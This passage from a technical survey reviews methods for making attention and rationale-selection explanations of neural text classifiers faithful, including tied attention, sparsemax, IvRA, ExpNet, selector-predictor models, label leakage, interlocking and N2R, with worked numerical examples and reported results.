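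| SST | 5.0 | 4.7 | 18.0 | 15.6 |
| AG News | 3.9 | 2.6 | 14.6 | 6.6 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 14.1 | 28.2 | 43.2 | 66.0 |
| IMDB | 13.4 | 14.0 | 43.3 | 26.5 |
| Anemia | 22.4 | 22.2 | 27.6 | 37.7 |

A larger loss is better because it shows that the prediction depends on which positions get the weight. Both training methods increased the loss on every dataset, while concatenation mostly made no difference. The residual connection performed much like concatenation, even though it made the vectors more informative about their own words than tying did on four of the five datasets. So a vector has to carry less evidence from other words as well as retain its own word, and tying penalises the evidence from other words. With tying, the average position in AG News gave the predicted class a probability of only 0.62.

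The size of these losses is hard to interpret. Making the weights uniform lowered the tied model's F1 on IMDB from 87.1 to 30.9, which is worse than guessing. The model probably classified most reviews as negative, since neutral words now sit close to the decision boundary and a small bias can determine the prediction. The test also changes only the weights, so it doesn't show that deleting a highlighted word would change the prediction.

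Depth seems to weaken the method. In preliminary experiments on IMDB, shuffling lowered the tied model's score by 43.3 points with one BiLSTM layer but by only 21.3 with three. There is therefore little evidence on whether tying would work in a 12-layer transformer. A very strong penalty would also stop the encoder from capturing interactions between words.

### Scaling the weights by word

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, leave the encoder as it is and add a second factor to the weighted sum:

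c = Σ a_i s_i h_i

The attention weight a_i depends on the whole text, but the score s_i depends only on the word at position i. In the simplest version, the model learns one number for each vocabulary word, multiplies the word's embedding by it and sums the elements of the result to get s_i. The ordinary classification loss trains these numbers along with the rest of the model. The idea comes from word-count classifiers. Chrysostomou and Aletras also describe an alternative by Mohankumar and colleagues (2020), who modified recurrent encoders so that the vectors of different words share less information.

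They tested the scaling with five encoders on five datasets by deleting words from the input. They ranked the words by attention weight, by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, and by the product of the two. These are the averages for dot-product attention with the simplest version:

| Ranking | Flip rate, top word, without scaling | With scaling | Share of words deleted before a flip, without scaling | With scaling |
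|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 5.4% | 4.3% | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Gradient | 6.9% | 10.9% | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Weight × gradient | 8.2% | 11.8% | 0.41 | 0.21 |

The raw weights became slightly worse at finding the single most important word, and only the rankings that use gradients improved by much. The equation suggests why. If w is the output layer's weight vector, the classifier's score is the sum of a_i s_i (w · h_i) over all positions. The gradient of that score with respect to a_i is s_i (w · h_i), so multiplying it by a_i gives exactly what position i adds to the score. In the running example, which has no s_i, this product is the last column of the table. The raw weight leaves out both s_i and w · h_i, and scaling moves some of the information about a word's importance into s_i. A builder who adds the scaling should therefore display the product of the weight and its gradient instead of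 the raw weight.

The gains also fit the idea that mixing is the problem. With the product ranking, the share of words deleted before a flip fell from 0.43 to 0.16 for a GRU, a recurrent encoder similar to a BiLSTM, but only from 0.17 to 0.15 for an encoder that processes each word separately. For BERT, it fell from 0.52 to 0.29. A variant that adds a small convolution didn't help BERT.

Some of the improvement probably comes from the classifier rather than the explanation, because scaling also made predictions easier to flip in most cases when other methods, such as integrated gradients, chose the words. Chrysostomou and Aletras report that their product ranking beat three such methods in 40 of 50 comparisons, but they ran those methods on classifiers without scaling. A fair comparison has to run every method on the same scaled classifier.

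### Setting weights to exactly zero

Softmax gives every token some weight, however small. Sparsemax is a replacement that can give tokens a weight of exactly zero:

a_i = max(0, e_i − τ)

where e_i is the score at position i and τ is the threshold that makes the weights add up to 1. In the running example, the scores for "not a waste of time" were 1.0, −1.0, 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5. The threshold is then 1, so "waste" gets all the weight and the other four words get none.

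The heat map is easier to read, but it now makes a positive prediction appear to rest on "waste" alone. The prediction still depends on "not", because the encoder has mixed "not" into the vector at "waste". Sparse weights over vectors therefore don't mean that the model uses few words, and the zeros make the map more misleading here because they suggest that "not" had no effect. *IvRA* (Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour, 2024) also cites a finding by Meister and colleagues (2021) that sparse attention doesn't necessarily give plausible explanations. Sparsemax seems worth using only with another method that ties the weights to the words.

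### Training on the measures themselves

IvRA is such a method. It is a module that computes one score per token from all the attention heads of a transformer, and Xie and colleagues train it directly on measures of explanation quality. It works in four steps:

1. In each head, the module multiplies every element of the query and key vectors by a learned weight and normalises the results: Q̃ = norm(ω_Q ⊙ Q) and K̃ = norm(ω_K ⊙ K), where ⊙ multiplies element by element.
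2. It compares each adjusted query with all the adjusted keys and averages over the L queries. This leaves one score per token for each head: ψ_h = (1/L) × Σ q̃_n K̃ᵀ, summed over positions n.
3. It multiplies each head's scores by a learned number λ_h and normalises them within the layer, giving Ψ_ℓ = norm([λ_h ψ_h]).
4. It multiplies each layer's result by a learned number η_ℓ, normalises again and adds up the layers: r = Σ norm([η_ℓ Ψ_ℓ]).

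The result, r, contains one score per token, and the scores add up to 1. "Norm" is either softmax or sparsemax. The element-level weights in the first step reduced the training losses most, and the layer-level weights reduced them least.

The module produces r alongside the prediction, and these equations don't use r to compute the prediction. Any faithfulness therefore has to come from training. Xie and colleagues add one or more of four losses to the classification loss. Two of them use R, the tokens with the top k% of scores, and p, the probability of the predicted class. After rearrangement, they are

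comprehensiveness loss = max(0, 1 − [log p(x) − log p(x without R)])

sufficiency loss = max(0, 0.1 + log p(x) − log p(R alone))

In the earlier review "Not bad, enjoyable", deleting "not" lowered p from 0.90 to 0.45, so the comprehensiveness loss for "not" is 1 − log 2 = 0.31. For "enjoyable", whose deletion lowered p only to 0.75, the loss is 0.82. The loss reaches zero once p has fallen to about 37% of its original value, so the model isn't trained to produce larger falls. The sufficiency loss reaches zero only if the rationale alone gives a probability about 10% higher than the full text does.

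Training the token scores with these losses requires some approximation of the cut at k%. A token is either in R or not, so a small change in its score usually changes nothing, and no gradient reaches the scores. Without an approximation, the losses train only the classifier's response to missing tokens.

The consistency loss asks for similar explanations of similar texts. For texts i and j, with H as the average of the model's internal vectors, it is

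consistency loss = KL(r_i ‖ r_j) / (distance between H_i and H_j + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. As written, this compares the scores position by position. In "a dull film" and "this film is dull", the same word is in second place in one text and fourth in the other, so the loss penalises the model for highlighting "dull" in both.

The simulatability loss trains a second model, the student, to reproduce the classifier's predictions and explanations. After each student update, training adjusts the classifier's attention parameters in the direction that would make the updated student more accurate. At test time the student receives only the texts, so it can't get the answer from the explanation. The loss measures how well explanations help train another model, which is useful but different from faithfulness.

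Xie and colleagues trained ELECTRA, an encoder similar to BERT, on each measure separately. These are the results on IMDB, with standard errors over five runs. SMaT is an earlier module that learns weights only for whole attention heads.

| Explanation | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, averaged over all layers | 0.115 ± 0.093 | 0.157 ± 0.051 |
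| Integrated gradients | 0.148 ± 0.033 | 0.147 ± 0.014 |
| LIME | 0.139 ± 0.092 | 0.131 ± 0.009 |
| SMaT | 0.275 ± 0.253 | 0.129 ± 0.012 |
| IvRA with softmax | 0.323 ± 0.080 | 0.132 ± 0.038 |
| IvRA with sparsemax | 0.273 ± 0.107 | 0.040 ± 0.030 |

The best comprehensiveness and the best sufficiency come from two different models with different normalisations. IvRA's lead over SMaT on comprehensiveness is well within the error. Training for sufficiency produced a large improvement in that score only with sparsemax; with softmax, the score was no better than LIME's.

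Softmax does better than sparsemax on comprehensiveness, possibly because sparsemax gives many tokens a score of zero. When the test deletes the top 20 or 50% of tokens, it may have to choose arbitrarily among those tied at zero. Xie and colleagues suggest instead that softmax does better because it spreads its weight over more words, but the test deletes the same number of tokens for both versions.

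The scores and the training losses use the same kind of deletion, so the method risks training on the test measure. Anyone who uses it should also run LIME on the trained classifier. If LIME's comprehensiveness has risen as much as that of the attention weights, the training has mainly changed how the classifier responds to deleted words. The results also depend heavily on the training settings. With Llama-2 as the base model, sufficiency on IMDB ranged from 0.016 to 0.278 across sixteen combinations of learning rate and decay, while plain averaged attention scored 0.180.

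Training on several measures at once gave worse results on every measure than training on that measure alone. Some decline is expected, since a model trained on only one measure doesn't have to trade it off against others. Xie and colleagues conclude that the measures conflict, though they didn't test this explanation separately. Simulatability and sufficiency conflicted least, perhaps because both favour short explanations. Adding consistency worsened the other measures most and also reduced accuracy most. This may be partly because consistency is compared position by position, so its loss rewards highlighting the same places regardless of the words, which conflicts with any loss that rewards finding the right words.

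### Training on human highlights

Training for faithfulness can make explanations less convincing. On film reviews with human highlights, Xie and colleagues measured how well each explanation ranked highlighted words above the others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Averaged attention scored 0.68, while the sparsemax model trained for comprehensiveness scored 0.62. Other researchers have trained attention to match the highlights and then checked whether it also became faithful.

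Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, classify how one entity in a sentence feels about or affects another. In "I respect my collaborator", an annotator would highlight "respect". Their model is an LSTM with pooling attention, and its training loss is

loss = classification loss + 0.3 × KL(A ‖ Â)

where Â is the model's attention and A divides the weight equally among the highlighted words.

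To test faithfulness, they replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token and found the word whose replacement lowered the model's confidence most. They then counted how many words ranked above it by attention and measured how much attention those words received in total. Random attention would give those words about half the total weight. The training data had included "unknown" tokens throughout, so these inputs were more like the training data than those in most deletion tests.

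The results differed completely between two datasets. In the GoodFor/BadFor corpus, which records whether one entity helps or harms another, the highlights average less than two words. Without attention training, Zhong and colleagues had to check 8.5 words on average, and 78% of the attention was on words above the most influential one. The ordinary attention was therefore worse than random. In "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare", for example, it favoured the target, "Medicare", and not "hurt". After attention training they had to check only 2.0 words, with 10% of the attention above the right one. Just 100 highlighted sentences gave almost the same result. (All these figures are for correct predictions.)

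On MPQA, a corpus of news texts with highlights of more than four words on average, the training made attention more convincing but not faithful. In about 700 comparisons, crowd workers preferred the trained attention 34.7% of the time and the untrained attention 18.0%, with the rest tied. When words were checked from most to least trained attention, it took 17 checks to find the most influential word, and the words ranked above it held 69% of the attention.

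Zhong and colleagues suspect the long highlights are the cause, because they include words the model doesn't need, such as "over" in "dissatisfaction over". The loss makes this likely, because if an annotator highlights "not a waste" in the running example, the KL term reaches zero only when "a" receives a third of the attention. But the two datasets also differ in task and style, and nobody shortened the MPQA highlights to see whether faithfulness improved. Anyone using human highlights should ask annotators for the fewest words that determine the label, and still test the result for faithfulness.

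Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, goes further and leaves the classifier untouched. ExpNet is a small network that learns to predict human highlights from the attention of a frozen BERT. For each token j, it takes 24 numbers from the last layer, which are the attention from [CLS] to j and from j to [CLS] in each of 12 heads. It then computes

score_j = sigmoid(w_2 · ReLU(W_1 f_j + b_1) + b_2)

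where f_j contains the 24 numbers and the hidden layer has 16 units. The whole network has only 417 trainable parameters. Its training loss is −α (1 − q)² log q, where q is the probability it gives to the correct answer (highlighted or not) and α is 0.6. The squared factor reduces the influence of tokens that are already easy, since most tokens aren't highlighted.

Mihaila trained ExpNet on two tasks at a time and tested it on a third. Its agreement with human highlights, measured by F1, was 0.398 for film-review sentences, 0.468 for judgements of grammar and 0.473 for hate speech, compared with 0.350, 0.356 and 0.396 for the best existing method on each task. The comparison isn't quite even, because the existing methods highlighted a fixed number of tokens, while the number ExpNet highlighted could vary. On the grammar task, random highlighting scored 0.387 and beat all twelve existing methods.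 When Mihaila compared the rankings of tokens instead, some gradient methods did slightly better than ExpNet on grammar and hate speech. For two of the three tasks, the training highlights came from a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although people annotated the test sets.

The evaluation measures agreement with people, which Mihaila defends by arguing that deletion tests create unfamiliar inputs. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't make agreement with people evidence of faithfulness. In the beer reviews where only "the" and "a" predicted the label, no annotator would have highlighted an article. A network trained on highlights would learn to give articles low scores, which would hide the shortcut that a developer most needs to find. ExpNet may suit readers who want to find the relevant passage quickly, but it is a poor choice for debugging or audits.

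### Attention over concepts

Gated Concept Adapters, from November 2026, also pool tokens by attention, but they first convert each token's vector into a shorter list of learned features called concepts. Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, attach one adapter to each selected layer of a transformer. Leaving out the constants, it computes

c_t = g_t ⊙ (W_up ReLU(W_down h_t))

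α_t = exp(v · c_t) / Σ exp(v · c_j), summed over all tokens j

pooled concepts = Σ α_t c_t

The gate g_t has a value between 0 and 1 for each concept, so the adapter can switch a concept off for one token and leave it on for another. The output layer receives only the pooled concepts from the different layers, combined using separate layer weights for each label. For emotion classification, Ranjbar and colleagues used 56 concepts in each of 12 layers. Afterwards, they used language models to help name the concepts from the phrases that activated them most.

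The training loss adds several penalties to the classification loss that, among other things, encourage the model to use few concepts per text, keep gates mostly closed and avoid duplicate concepts. None of these penalties trains the token weights α_t to match the effect of deleting each token.

To test whether the model uses its concepts, Ranjbar and colleagues zeroed the ten pooled values that most supported an emotion label. The label's probability fell by 0.283 on average, compared with 0.001 when they zeroed ten random values. The fall was larger, at 0.371, in an otherwise similar model trained without the penalties, so the penalties don't explain the effect on this task. They made a clear difference on AG News, where zeroing the chosen concepts lowered the probability by 0.395 more than zeroing random ones with the penalties, and by 0.049 more without them.

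These tests change the concepts only after the model has pooled the tokens, so they leave the token weights themselves untested. A builder who wants to highlight words with this design should not simply display α_t, which has no sign and is the same for every label. Once the model has computed its token and layer weights for a text, the remaining steps are linear, so each position's share of the score for label k is

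Σ b_kℓ α_tℓ (w_k · c_tℓ), summed over layers ℓ

where b_kℓ is the weight of layer ℓ for that label and w_k is the output layer's weight vector. This gives a signed score for each label, which the builder can check with planted tokens or mosaics. It still describes positions in a transformer that has mixed the words.

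## How to make the classifier read only the selected tokens

A classifier with soft weights can still use any word, whatever its heat map shows. Hard selection prevents this: a selector network chooses which tokens to keep and passes only those to a predictor network. The other tokens are deleted before the predictor's encoder runs, so the encoder cannot mix them into the vectors of their neighbours.

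### The selector and the predictor

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, introduced this design for neural text classifiers. For a text X of T tokens, the selector computes a probability of keeping each token and draws a mask M, a list of T zeros and ones. The rationale is

M ⊙ X = (m_1 x_1, …, m_T x_T)

where x_t is the embedding of token t, so a zero in the mask wipes out that embedding. The predictor is an ordinary classifier that receives M ⊙ X instead of X. The training data contain only the texts and their labels, without any highlighted words. Training minimises the average, over the masks the selector might draw, of

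cost = prediction loss + λ_1 Σ m_t + λ_2 Σ |m_t − m_{t−1}|

The second term penalises every token kept. Without it, the selector could keep the whole text, and the system would be an ordinary classifier. The third term penalises each switch between keeping and dropping, which favours phrases over scattered words. In "not a waste of time", the penalty for keeping "not a waste" is 3λ_1 + λ_2, while the penalty for keeping "not", "waste" and "time" is 3λ_1 + 4λ_2. Many later systems penalise the distance between the share of tokens kept and a target share, such as 10%, because a target is easier to set than a penalty per token.

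Lei and colleagues tested the design on beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate. In 994 of the reviews, annotators had marked which sentences discuss which aspect. The table shows the share of selected words that were in the sentences marked for the relevant aspect.

| Method | Appearance (13–14% of words kept) | Smell (7%) | Palate (7%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on words and word pairs | 38.3% | 21.6% | 24.9% |
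| Pooling attention, top words | 80.6% | 88.4% | 65.3% |
| Selector and predictor | 96.3% | 95.1% | 80.2% |

These figures, like most published results for selection models, measure agreement with people, so they are evidence of plausibility. The case for faithfulness is that the classifier never reads the deleted tokens.

### What the deletion guarantees

Once the selector has fixed the mask, a deleted token cannot affect the predictor's output. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) call this property certification of exclusion in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*. A tester can check it by replacing the deleted tokens with other words while holding the mask fixed, and the output must stay exactly the same. If it changes, the builder has probably applied the mask after an encoder had already mixed information between tokens, or has given the predictor something else computed from the full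 text.

The guarantee doesn't explain why the selector chose these tokens. The selector reads the whole text, so a deleted word can still change the decision by changing the mask. In the earlier task of telling surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, a selector could use "she" to decide whether to keep a sentence about operations or one about a clinic. The predictor would never receive "she", but the decision would still depend on gender. An auditor who swaps "she" for "he" therefore has to rerun the selector as well as the predictor.

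### Ways to train through a yes-or-no choice

Training requires calculating how a small change in the selector would change the loss, but each mask value jumps from 0 to 1 with no values in between. Averaging the loss over all possible masks is also impossible for most texts. A 145-word beer review has 2^145 possible masks, or about 4 × 10^43.

Lei and colleagues use a version of REINFORCE, a method that estimates the gradient from a few sampled masks:

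gradient ≈ average over samples of cost(M) × ∂ log p(M | X) / ∂θ

where θ stands for the selector's parameters. Suppose the selector keeps a certain word with probability 0.5, and the cost is 0.2 with the word and 0.9 without it. The true gradient with respect to that probability is 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7, so training should raise the probability. A sample that keeps the word gives an estimate of 0.2 / 0.5 = +0.4, and a sample that drops it gives −0.9 / 0.5 = −1.8. The two average to −0.7, but half of the samples point in the wrong direction. Guerreiro and Martins (2021), in *SPECTRA*, describe models trained by sampling as brittle, because their results depend heavily on the settings and vary between runs.

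Gumbel-softmax reduces noise in the gradient. It adds random numbers to the scores for keeping and dropping a token, then applies a softmax that pushes the result close to 0 or 1. The result changes smoothly with the scores, so ordinary backpropagation works. Implementations often round the result to 0 or 1 before passing it to the predictor and use the unrounded value only to compute the gradient. This makes the gradient slightly wrong on average but much steadier. Liu and colleagues sample each token's mask this way.

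Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, wanted exact zeros and ones without REINFORCE. For each token, the selector computes two positive numbers, a and b, that shape a distribution called HardKuma. A mask value then comes from a random number u between 0 and 1 in three steps:

1. Compute k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a), which also lies between 0 and 1.
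2. Stretch it to a slightly wider range, for example t = −0.1 + 1.2k.
3. Cut off the ends: m = min(1, max(0, t)).

With a = b = 0.5, HardKuma turns the random numbers 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 into mask values of 0, 0.58 and 1. About 16% of draws give exactly 0 and 21% give exactly 1. The chance of a zero has a simple formula, so training can compute the expected number of kept tokens and adjust the length penalty until that number reaches a target. On beer reviews, with the same share of words kept, 89.8% of the words HardKuma selected for palate were in the right sentences, compared with 80.5% for the researchers' reimplementation of the original method. The gains for appearance and smell were 3.3 and 1.7 percentage points.

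SPECTRA removes the randomness altogether. Its selector gives each token a score s_t and finds the mask that maximises

Σ s_t m_t + Σ r_t m_t m_{t+1} − ½ Σ m_t²

with every m_t between 0 and 1 and Σ m_t at most B. The numbers r_t reward keeping neighbouring tokens, and B is a budget. With every r_t at zero, the solution is m_t = s_t − τ, cut off at 0 and 1, where τ is just large enough to meet the budget. Take the scores from the running example, which were 1.0, −1.0, 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5 for "not a waste of time". With a budget of 2, τ is 0.25 and the mask is 0.75, 0, 1, 0 and 0.25. The same text always gives the same mask, and the gradient is exact. Guerreiro and Martins found that SPECTRA varied less between runs than earlier methods and matched or beat them on performance and on agreement with human highlights.

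In the example, a budget of two words let three words through, two of them at reduced strength. HardKuma can also produce values between 0 and 1 when the finished model runs. An interface has to highlight every token with a mask value above zero, because the guarantee covers only tokens at exactly zero.

FRESH, the method in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, avoids backpropagating through the token selection. The builder first scores the tokens of each text with any importance method, such as the attention weights or gradients of an ordinary classifier, and uses the scores to pick a short extract. A separate predictor then learns to classify the extracts. The importance scores don't have to be faithful, because the new predictor sees only the extract, which guarantees that its predictions depend on nothing else in the text. The extract therefore explains the new predictor,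 not the classifier that supplied the scores. FRESH seems the best method for most builders to try first, because each step uses standard training and can be checked separately.

### When the choice of tokens encodes the label

A selector that reads the whole text can classify it and pass the answer to the predictor through its choice of tokens. Suppose every review contains a comma and a full stop. The selector keeps only the comma if the review looks positive and only the full stop if it looks negative, and the predictor learns that a lone comma means "positive". Take "Not bad, enjoyable." with a charge of 0.1 per token and none for switches. With invented probabilities, the costs are:

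| Tokens kept | Probability of "positive" | Prediction loss | Length charge | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not bad" | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| The comma | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

Training favours selecting the comma. The exclusion guarantee still holds, because "not", "bad" and "enjoyable" never reach the predictor, but the highlighted comma doesn't describe the film.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) prove in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that a selector tends to encode the label in its choice of features when it trains together with the classifier and each kept feature adds a penalty. If the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the solution with the lowest loss keeps at most one feature. They also trained L2X, a selection method that keeps a fixed number of features, to classify handwritten digits from a single pixel,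 and it was right 96.0% of the time. On the same pixels, EVAL-X, their evaluator trained on randomly masked inputs, was right only 11.4% of the time, about the same as guessing among ten digits.

The symptom is high accuracy from tokens that carry no meaning. To confirm the problem, the tester can give the predictor a lone comma from a negative review. If the predictor answers "positive", it relies on the code.

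The selector can also leave out a word whose only role is to determine which other words count, and this fault is harder to notice. Suppose the first word of a review says whether the rating is for the food or the service. The selector can use that word to choose the right sentence, then drop it. The reader sees a sentence about the food but not why the service didn't matter. In Jethani and colleagues' artificial datasets, one feature had this role in every example. Three methods that train the selector and classifier together selected it between 24% and 62% of the time.

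REAL-X trains the predictor only on random masks that keep each feature with probability 0.5. The selector still learns from the predictor's output, but the predictor never trains on the selector's choices, so it cannot learn to infer the label from which features were selected. REAL-X selected the deciding feature every time. On the digits, its accuracy was 93.8% measured with its own predictor and 86.7% with EVAL-X, while the accuracy of INVASE, another joint method, fell from 93.1% to 50.3%. The comparison favours REAL-X somewhat, because its predictor and EVAL-X have the same training objective. REAL-X also selected more useless features than INVASE on the artificial data, up to 10.7% of its selections.

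Jethani and colleagues didn't test REAL-X on text. A builder who adapts it should probably vary the masking rate, as masked fine-tuning does, because a typical rationale keeps 10% of the tokens rather than half. Random masks also don't protect against the trick Hsia and colleagues used on EVAL-X, highlighting words typical of the predicted class. FRESH doesn't reward the selector for inventing a code, but its predictor trains on the selected text and can still learn one if high importance scores fall on different kinds of tokens in each class.

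### When the two parts lock each other in

Even without a code, joint training can settle on a poor selection. Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, call this interlocking. Suppose the selector can keep either "pours", which is a weak clue to a beer's rating, or "delicious", which is a strong one. These are invented losses for two predictors, each trained on one of the words:

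| Predictor trained on | Loss with "pours" | Loss with "delicious" |
|---|---|---|
| "pours" | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| "delicious" | 0.8 | 0.1 |

If the selector happens to start with "pours", the predictor adapts to it. When the selector later selects "delicious", the loss rises from 0.5 to 0.8, because the predictor has not been trained on that word. The selector goes back to "pours", although both parts would perform much better if they switched together.

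Yu and colleagues trace the problem to the shape of the training objective. For a fixed predictor, the average loss is linear in how often the selector makes each choice. The lowest loss any predictor can reach is the minimum of these linear functions, so it is concave. The loss for a mixture of two selections is therefore never lower than the weighted average of their separate losses, and training tends to settle on one selection, which may be the wrong one.

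One test for interlocking is to give the predictor a better rationale, such as words that annotators highlighted. If the loss is higher on this rationale than on the selector's choices, the predictor has adapted to those choices. Large differences between random seeds are another warning sign.

Yu and colleagues' remedy, A2R, adds a second path in which a predictor reads the full text through soft attention weights. This path makes the objective more convex, which offsets some of the concavity. *Interlock-Free Multi-Aspect Rationalization for Text Classification* (2022) argues that A2R cannot guarantee an escape, handles only one aspect at a time and requires choosing how much convexity to add.

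Later comparisons of A2R with the plain design are mixed. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (Yuan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists results for BERT on beer appearance in which A2R raises agreement with human highlights from an F1 of 25.2 to 34.3. In the tests in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2024), A2R agreed with highlights no better than the plain design did. FRESH cannot interlock, because its selector doesn't learn from the predictor.

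### Cues that the selection creates

Selection can create misleading patterns that are absent from the full dataset. Suppose 100 positive and 100 negative reviews all contain a full stop, so the full stop predicts nothing. An untrained selector happens to keep it in 60 of the positive reviews and 40 of the negative ones. Of the texts in which the predictor receives a full stop, 60% are positive, so the predictor learns to associate full stops with positive reviews. This rewards the selector for keeping more full stops in positive reviews, which strengthens the pattern. The full stop can then become the same kind of code as the comma, though the pattern began as an accident of sampling.

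Liu and colleagues found a positive beer review for which the trained selector kept only a full stop, though they say they picked the example for effect. In another experiment, they trained the selector to keep about 10% of each text but did not reward it for helping the prediction. A predictor trained on these extracts reached about 95% accuracy on the training texts. A predictor trained on full texts reached only about 58% on the same extracts, so the extracts contained little real evidence.

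This experiment is less conclusive than it looks because the first predictor did much worse on new texts. It had probably memorised many of the extracts, which can happen even when the selection has no pattern. A better test uses an attacker, a third network that selects tokens from each text to make the predictor choose the wrong class. If the predictor relies on full stops, the attacker can make it label a negative review "positive" by selecting the full stop. Liu and colleagues report that such attacks succeeded very often against ordinary selection models.

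The remedy, A2I, trains the predictor to give all classes equal probability whenever it receives the attacker's selection. With two classes, attacks then succeeded only about half the time, the rate expected from random answers. Agreement with human highlights rose in all nine beer-review settings, by 0.9 to 9.0 points of F1. Each setting used a single random seed, but an improvement in all nine is unlikely to be luck.

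The attacker could also pick real evidence, such as praise in a mostly negative review. The same praise then has two training targets, 1 in positive reviews and 0.5 in attacks on negative ones. If the praise is at least as common in positive reviews as in these attacks, its average target is at least (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75, so the predictor still classifies it as positive. But the predicted probability may be too low, so it needs checking after this training if it will be used along with the class.

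### Token vectors that are too alike

The early selection models used small recurrent encoders, and replacing these with BERT often makes the rationales worse. Yuan and colleagues report that, for the smell of beers, the original design's agreement with human highlights was 41.8 with a one-layer GRU, 44.9 with a three-layer GRU and 32.0 with BERT.

A text counted as a failure if the prediction was right but the rationale contained at most 20% of the tokens people had highlighted and was at least 30% punctuation or function words, such as articles and prepositions. By this standard, BERT failed on 47.7% of the test texts, much more often than the GRU. A builder can measure the share of punctuation and function words without human highlights.

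Yuan and colleagues blame the encoder's mixing. The selector has to tell two tokens' vectors apart to choose between them, and the vectors are much more alike in the last layer of BERT-like models than in the middle layers. They measure this by adding up how much each element of the vectors varies between the tokens of a text. That total would also fall if all the vectors became shorter, so it doesn't measure similarity alone. Brunner and colleagues could still identify most tokens from BERT's last-layer vectors, which suggests that the vectors are harder to separate but not identical.

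The proposed remedy, PLMR, splits one pretrained model between selecting tokens and classifying. In a 12-layer BERT, the first seven layers select and the remaining five classify. Tokens are removed in two stages, so less irrelevant context mixes into the ones that are kept. An extra loss trains the classifying layers to do at least as well from the selected tokens as from the full text. With 10% of the tokens kept, agreement with human highlights rose from 25.2 to 56.8 for appearance, from 32.0 to 64.0 for smell and from 29.7 to 50.2 for palate. Most of the gain remained without the extra loss, so it comes mainly from selecting in the middle layers.

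But PLMR doesn't guarantee that the classifier reads only the selected tokens, because it applies its masks after several layers have already mixed information between tokens. If the later layers continue from these mixed vectors, information from a deleted token can still reach the predictor. A builder who needs the guarantee can use the middle layers only to choose the tokens, then run the chosen tokens through a separate encoder from the beginning. This takes a second run, and PLMR's results may not carry over.

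### The dispute over mutual information

Most selection models aim for the rationale Z that shares the most information with the label Y:

I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before reading anything, and H(Y | Z) is what remains after reading the rationale. The dataset fixes H(Y), so the best rationale leaves the least uncertainty. In practice, the predictor's loss is a proxy for that uncertainty.

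One criticism is that this loss measures the wrong thing, because the predictor learns both from the tokens and from the fact that the selector chose them. Jethani and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues in their work on selection cues, argue that the selector's choice can make an uninformative token look useful. Their remedies change how the predictor trains but keep the same aim.

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Free from MMI*, object to the aim of maximizing mutual information because its returns diminish. Suppose a review says "The food is very delicious, and I like it very much", and the predictor is 95% sure of the class from either half and 99% sure from both. If the two classes are equally common, the first half selected supplies 0.71 bits of information and the other adds only 0.21. Once the selector has found one half, finding the other therefore improves the training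 objective much less.

The researchers tested this by replacing some of the human-highlighted tokens with random ones from the same text. Once more than about 60% of the highlighted tokens were present, adding the rest reduced the loss only slowly. But the length of the output vector from the predictor's encoder kept growing, and grew faster as the last highlighted tokens were added.

Their alternative, N2R, trains the selector to make that vector long:

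selector loss = −log ‖Enc(Z)‖

The predictor still trains on the labels. The idea is that a trained network responds strongly only to input in the directions its weights have learned, so a long vector means the network can use the input. This table shows F1 agreement with human highlights over five runs, with about 15% of the tokens kept.

| Dataset | Information only | Vector length only | Both |
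|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 66.5 | 72.7 | 75.2 |
| Beer, smell | 65.8 | 68.7 | 71.3 |
| Hotel, service | 46.8 | 48.6 | 49.5 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 35.6 | 39.8 | 40.4 |

Whether diminishing returns are a fault depends on the purpose of the rationale. Lei and colleagues wanted a short text that is enough for the prediction, which one half of the sentence provides, but someone who wants all the evidence needs both halves. The argument also applies only to redundant evidence. For "not" and "bad", the second word can add more information than it would alone, because each word changes the meaning of the other.

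Because vector length has no sign, using it as a target can reward words that support the wrong class as well as the right one. Combining the two targets gave the best results, which suggests that training still needs information about the label, especially early on, when the selector hasn't yet found much of the evidence. The table compares selections with human highlights, so it doesn't show which target gives a more faithful account of the model.

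### One network that selects and classifies

Brinner and Zarrieß reject training the classifier on rationales. In their rationalized transformer predictor (RTP), one network reads the full text and produces both the class probabilities and a mask for each class. Separate masks are useful when a text belongs to several classes, because an ordinary selector gives one rationale for all of them.

The network computes two numbers for each word, a weight w_i and a width σ_i. The mask value at position j is

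m_j = sigmoid(Σ w_i exp(−d(i, j)² / σ_i)), summed over all words i

where d(i, j) is the distance between the words. A large width spreads a word's influence to its neighbours, so the mask covers phrases without a separate charge for switches. For example, a word with a weight of 3 and a width of 2 gives itself a mask value of 0.95 and its neighbours 0.86, if no other word has any influence.

To train the masks, the method builds two altered texts for each correct class c:

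kept text = m x + (1 − m) b

remaining text = (1 − m) x + m b

where b is an uninformative embedding, such as the one for padding. Both go back through the same network. The loss rewards masks for which the kept text gives the right label and the remaining text gives class c a low probability. This step treats the network as fixed when it judges the altered texts, so the classifier doesn't learn to respond to them. There is no sampling, no second network to lock in and no predictor that could learn a code.

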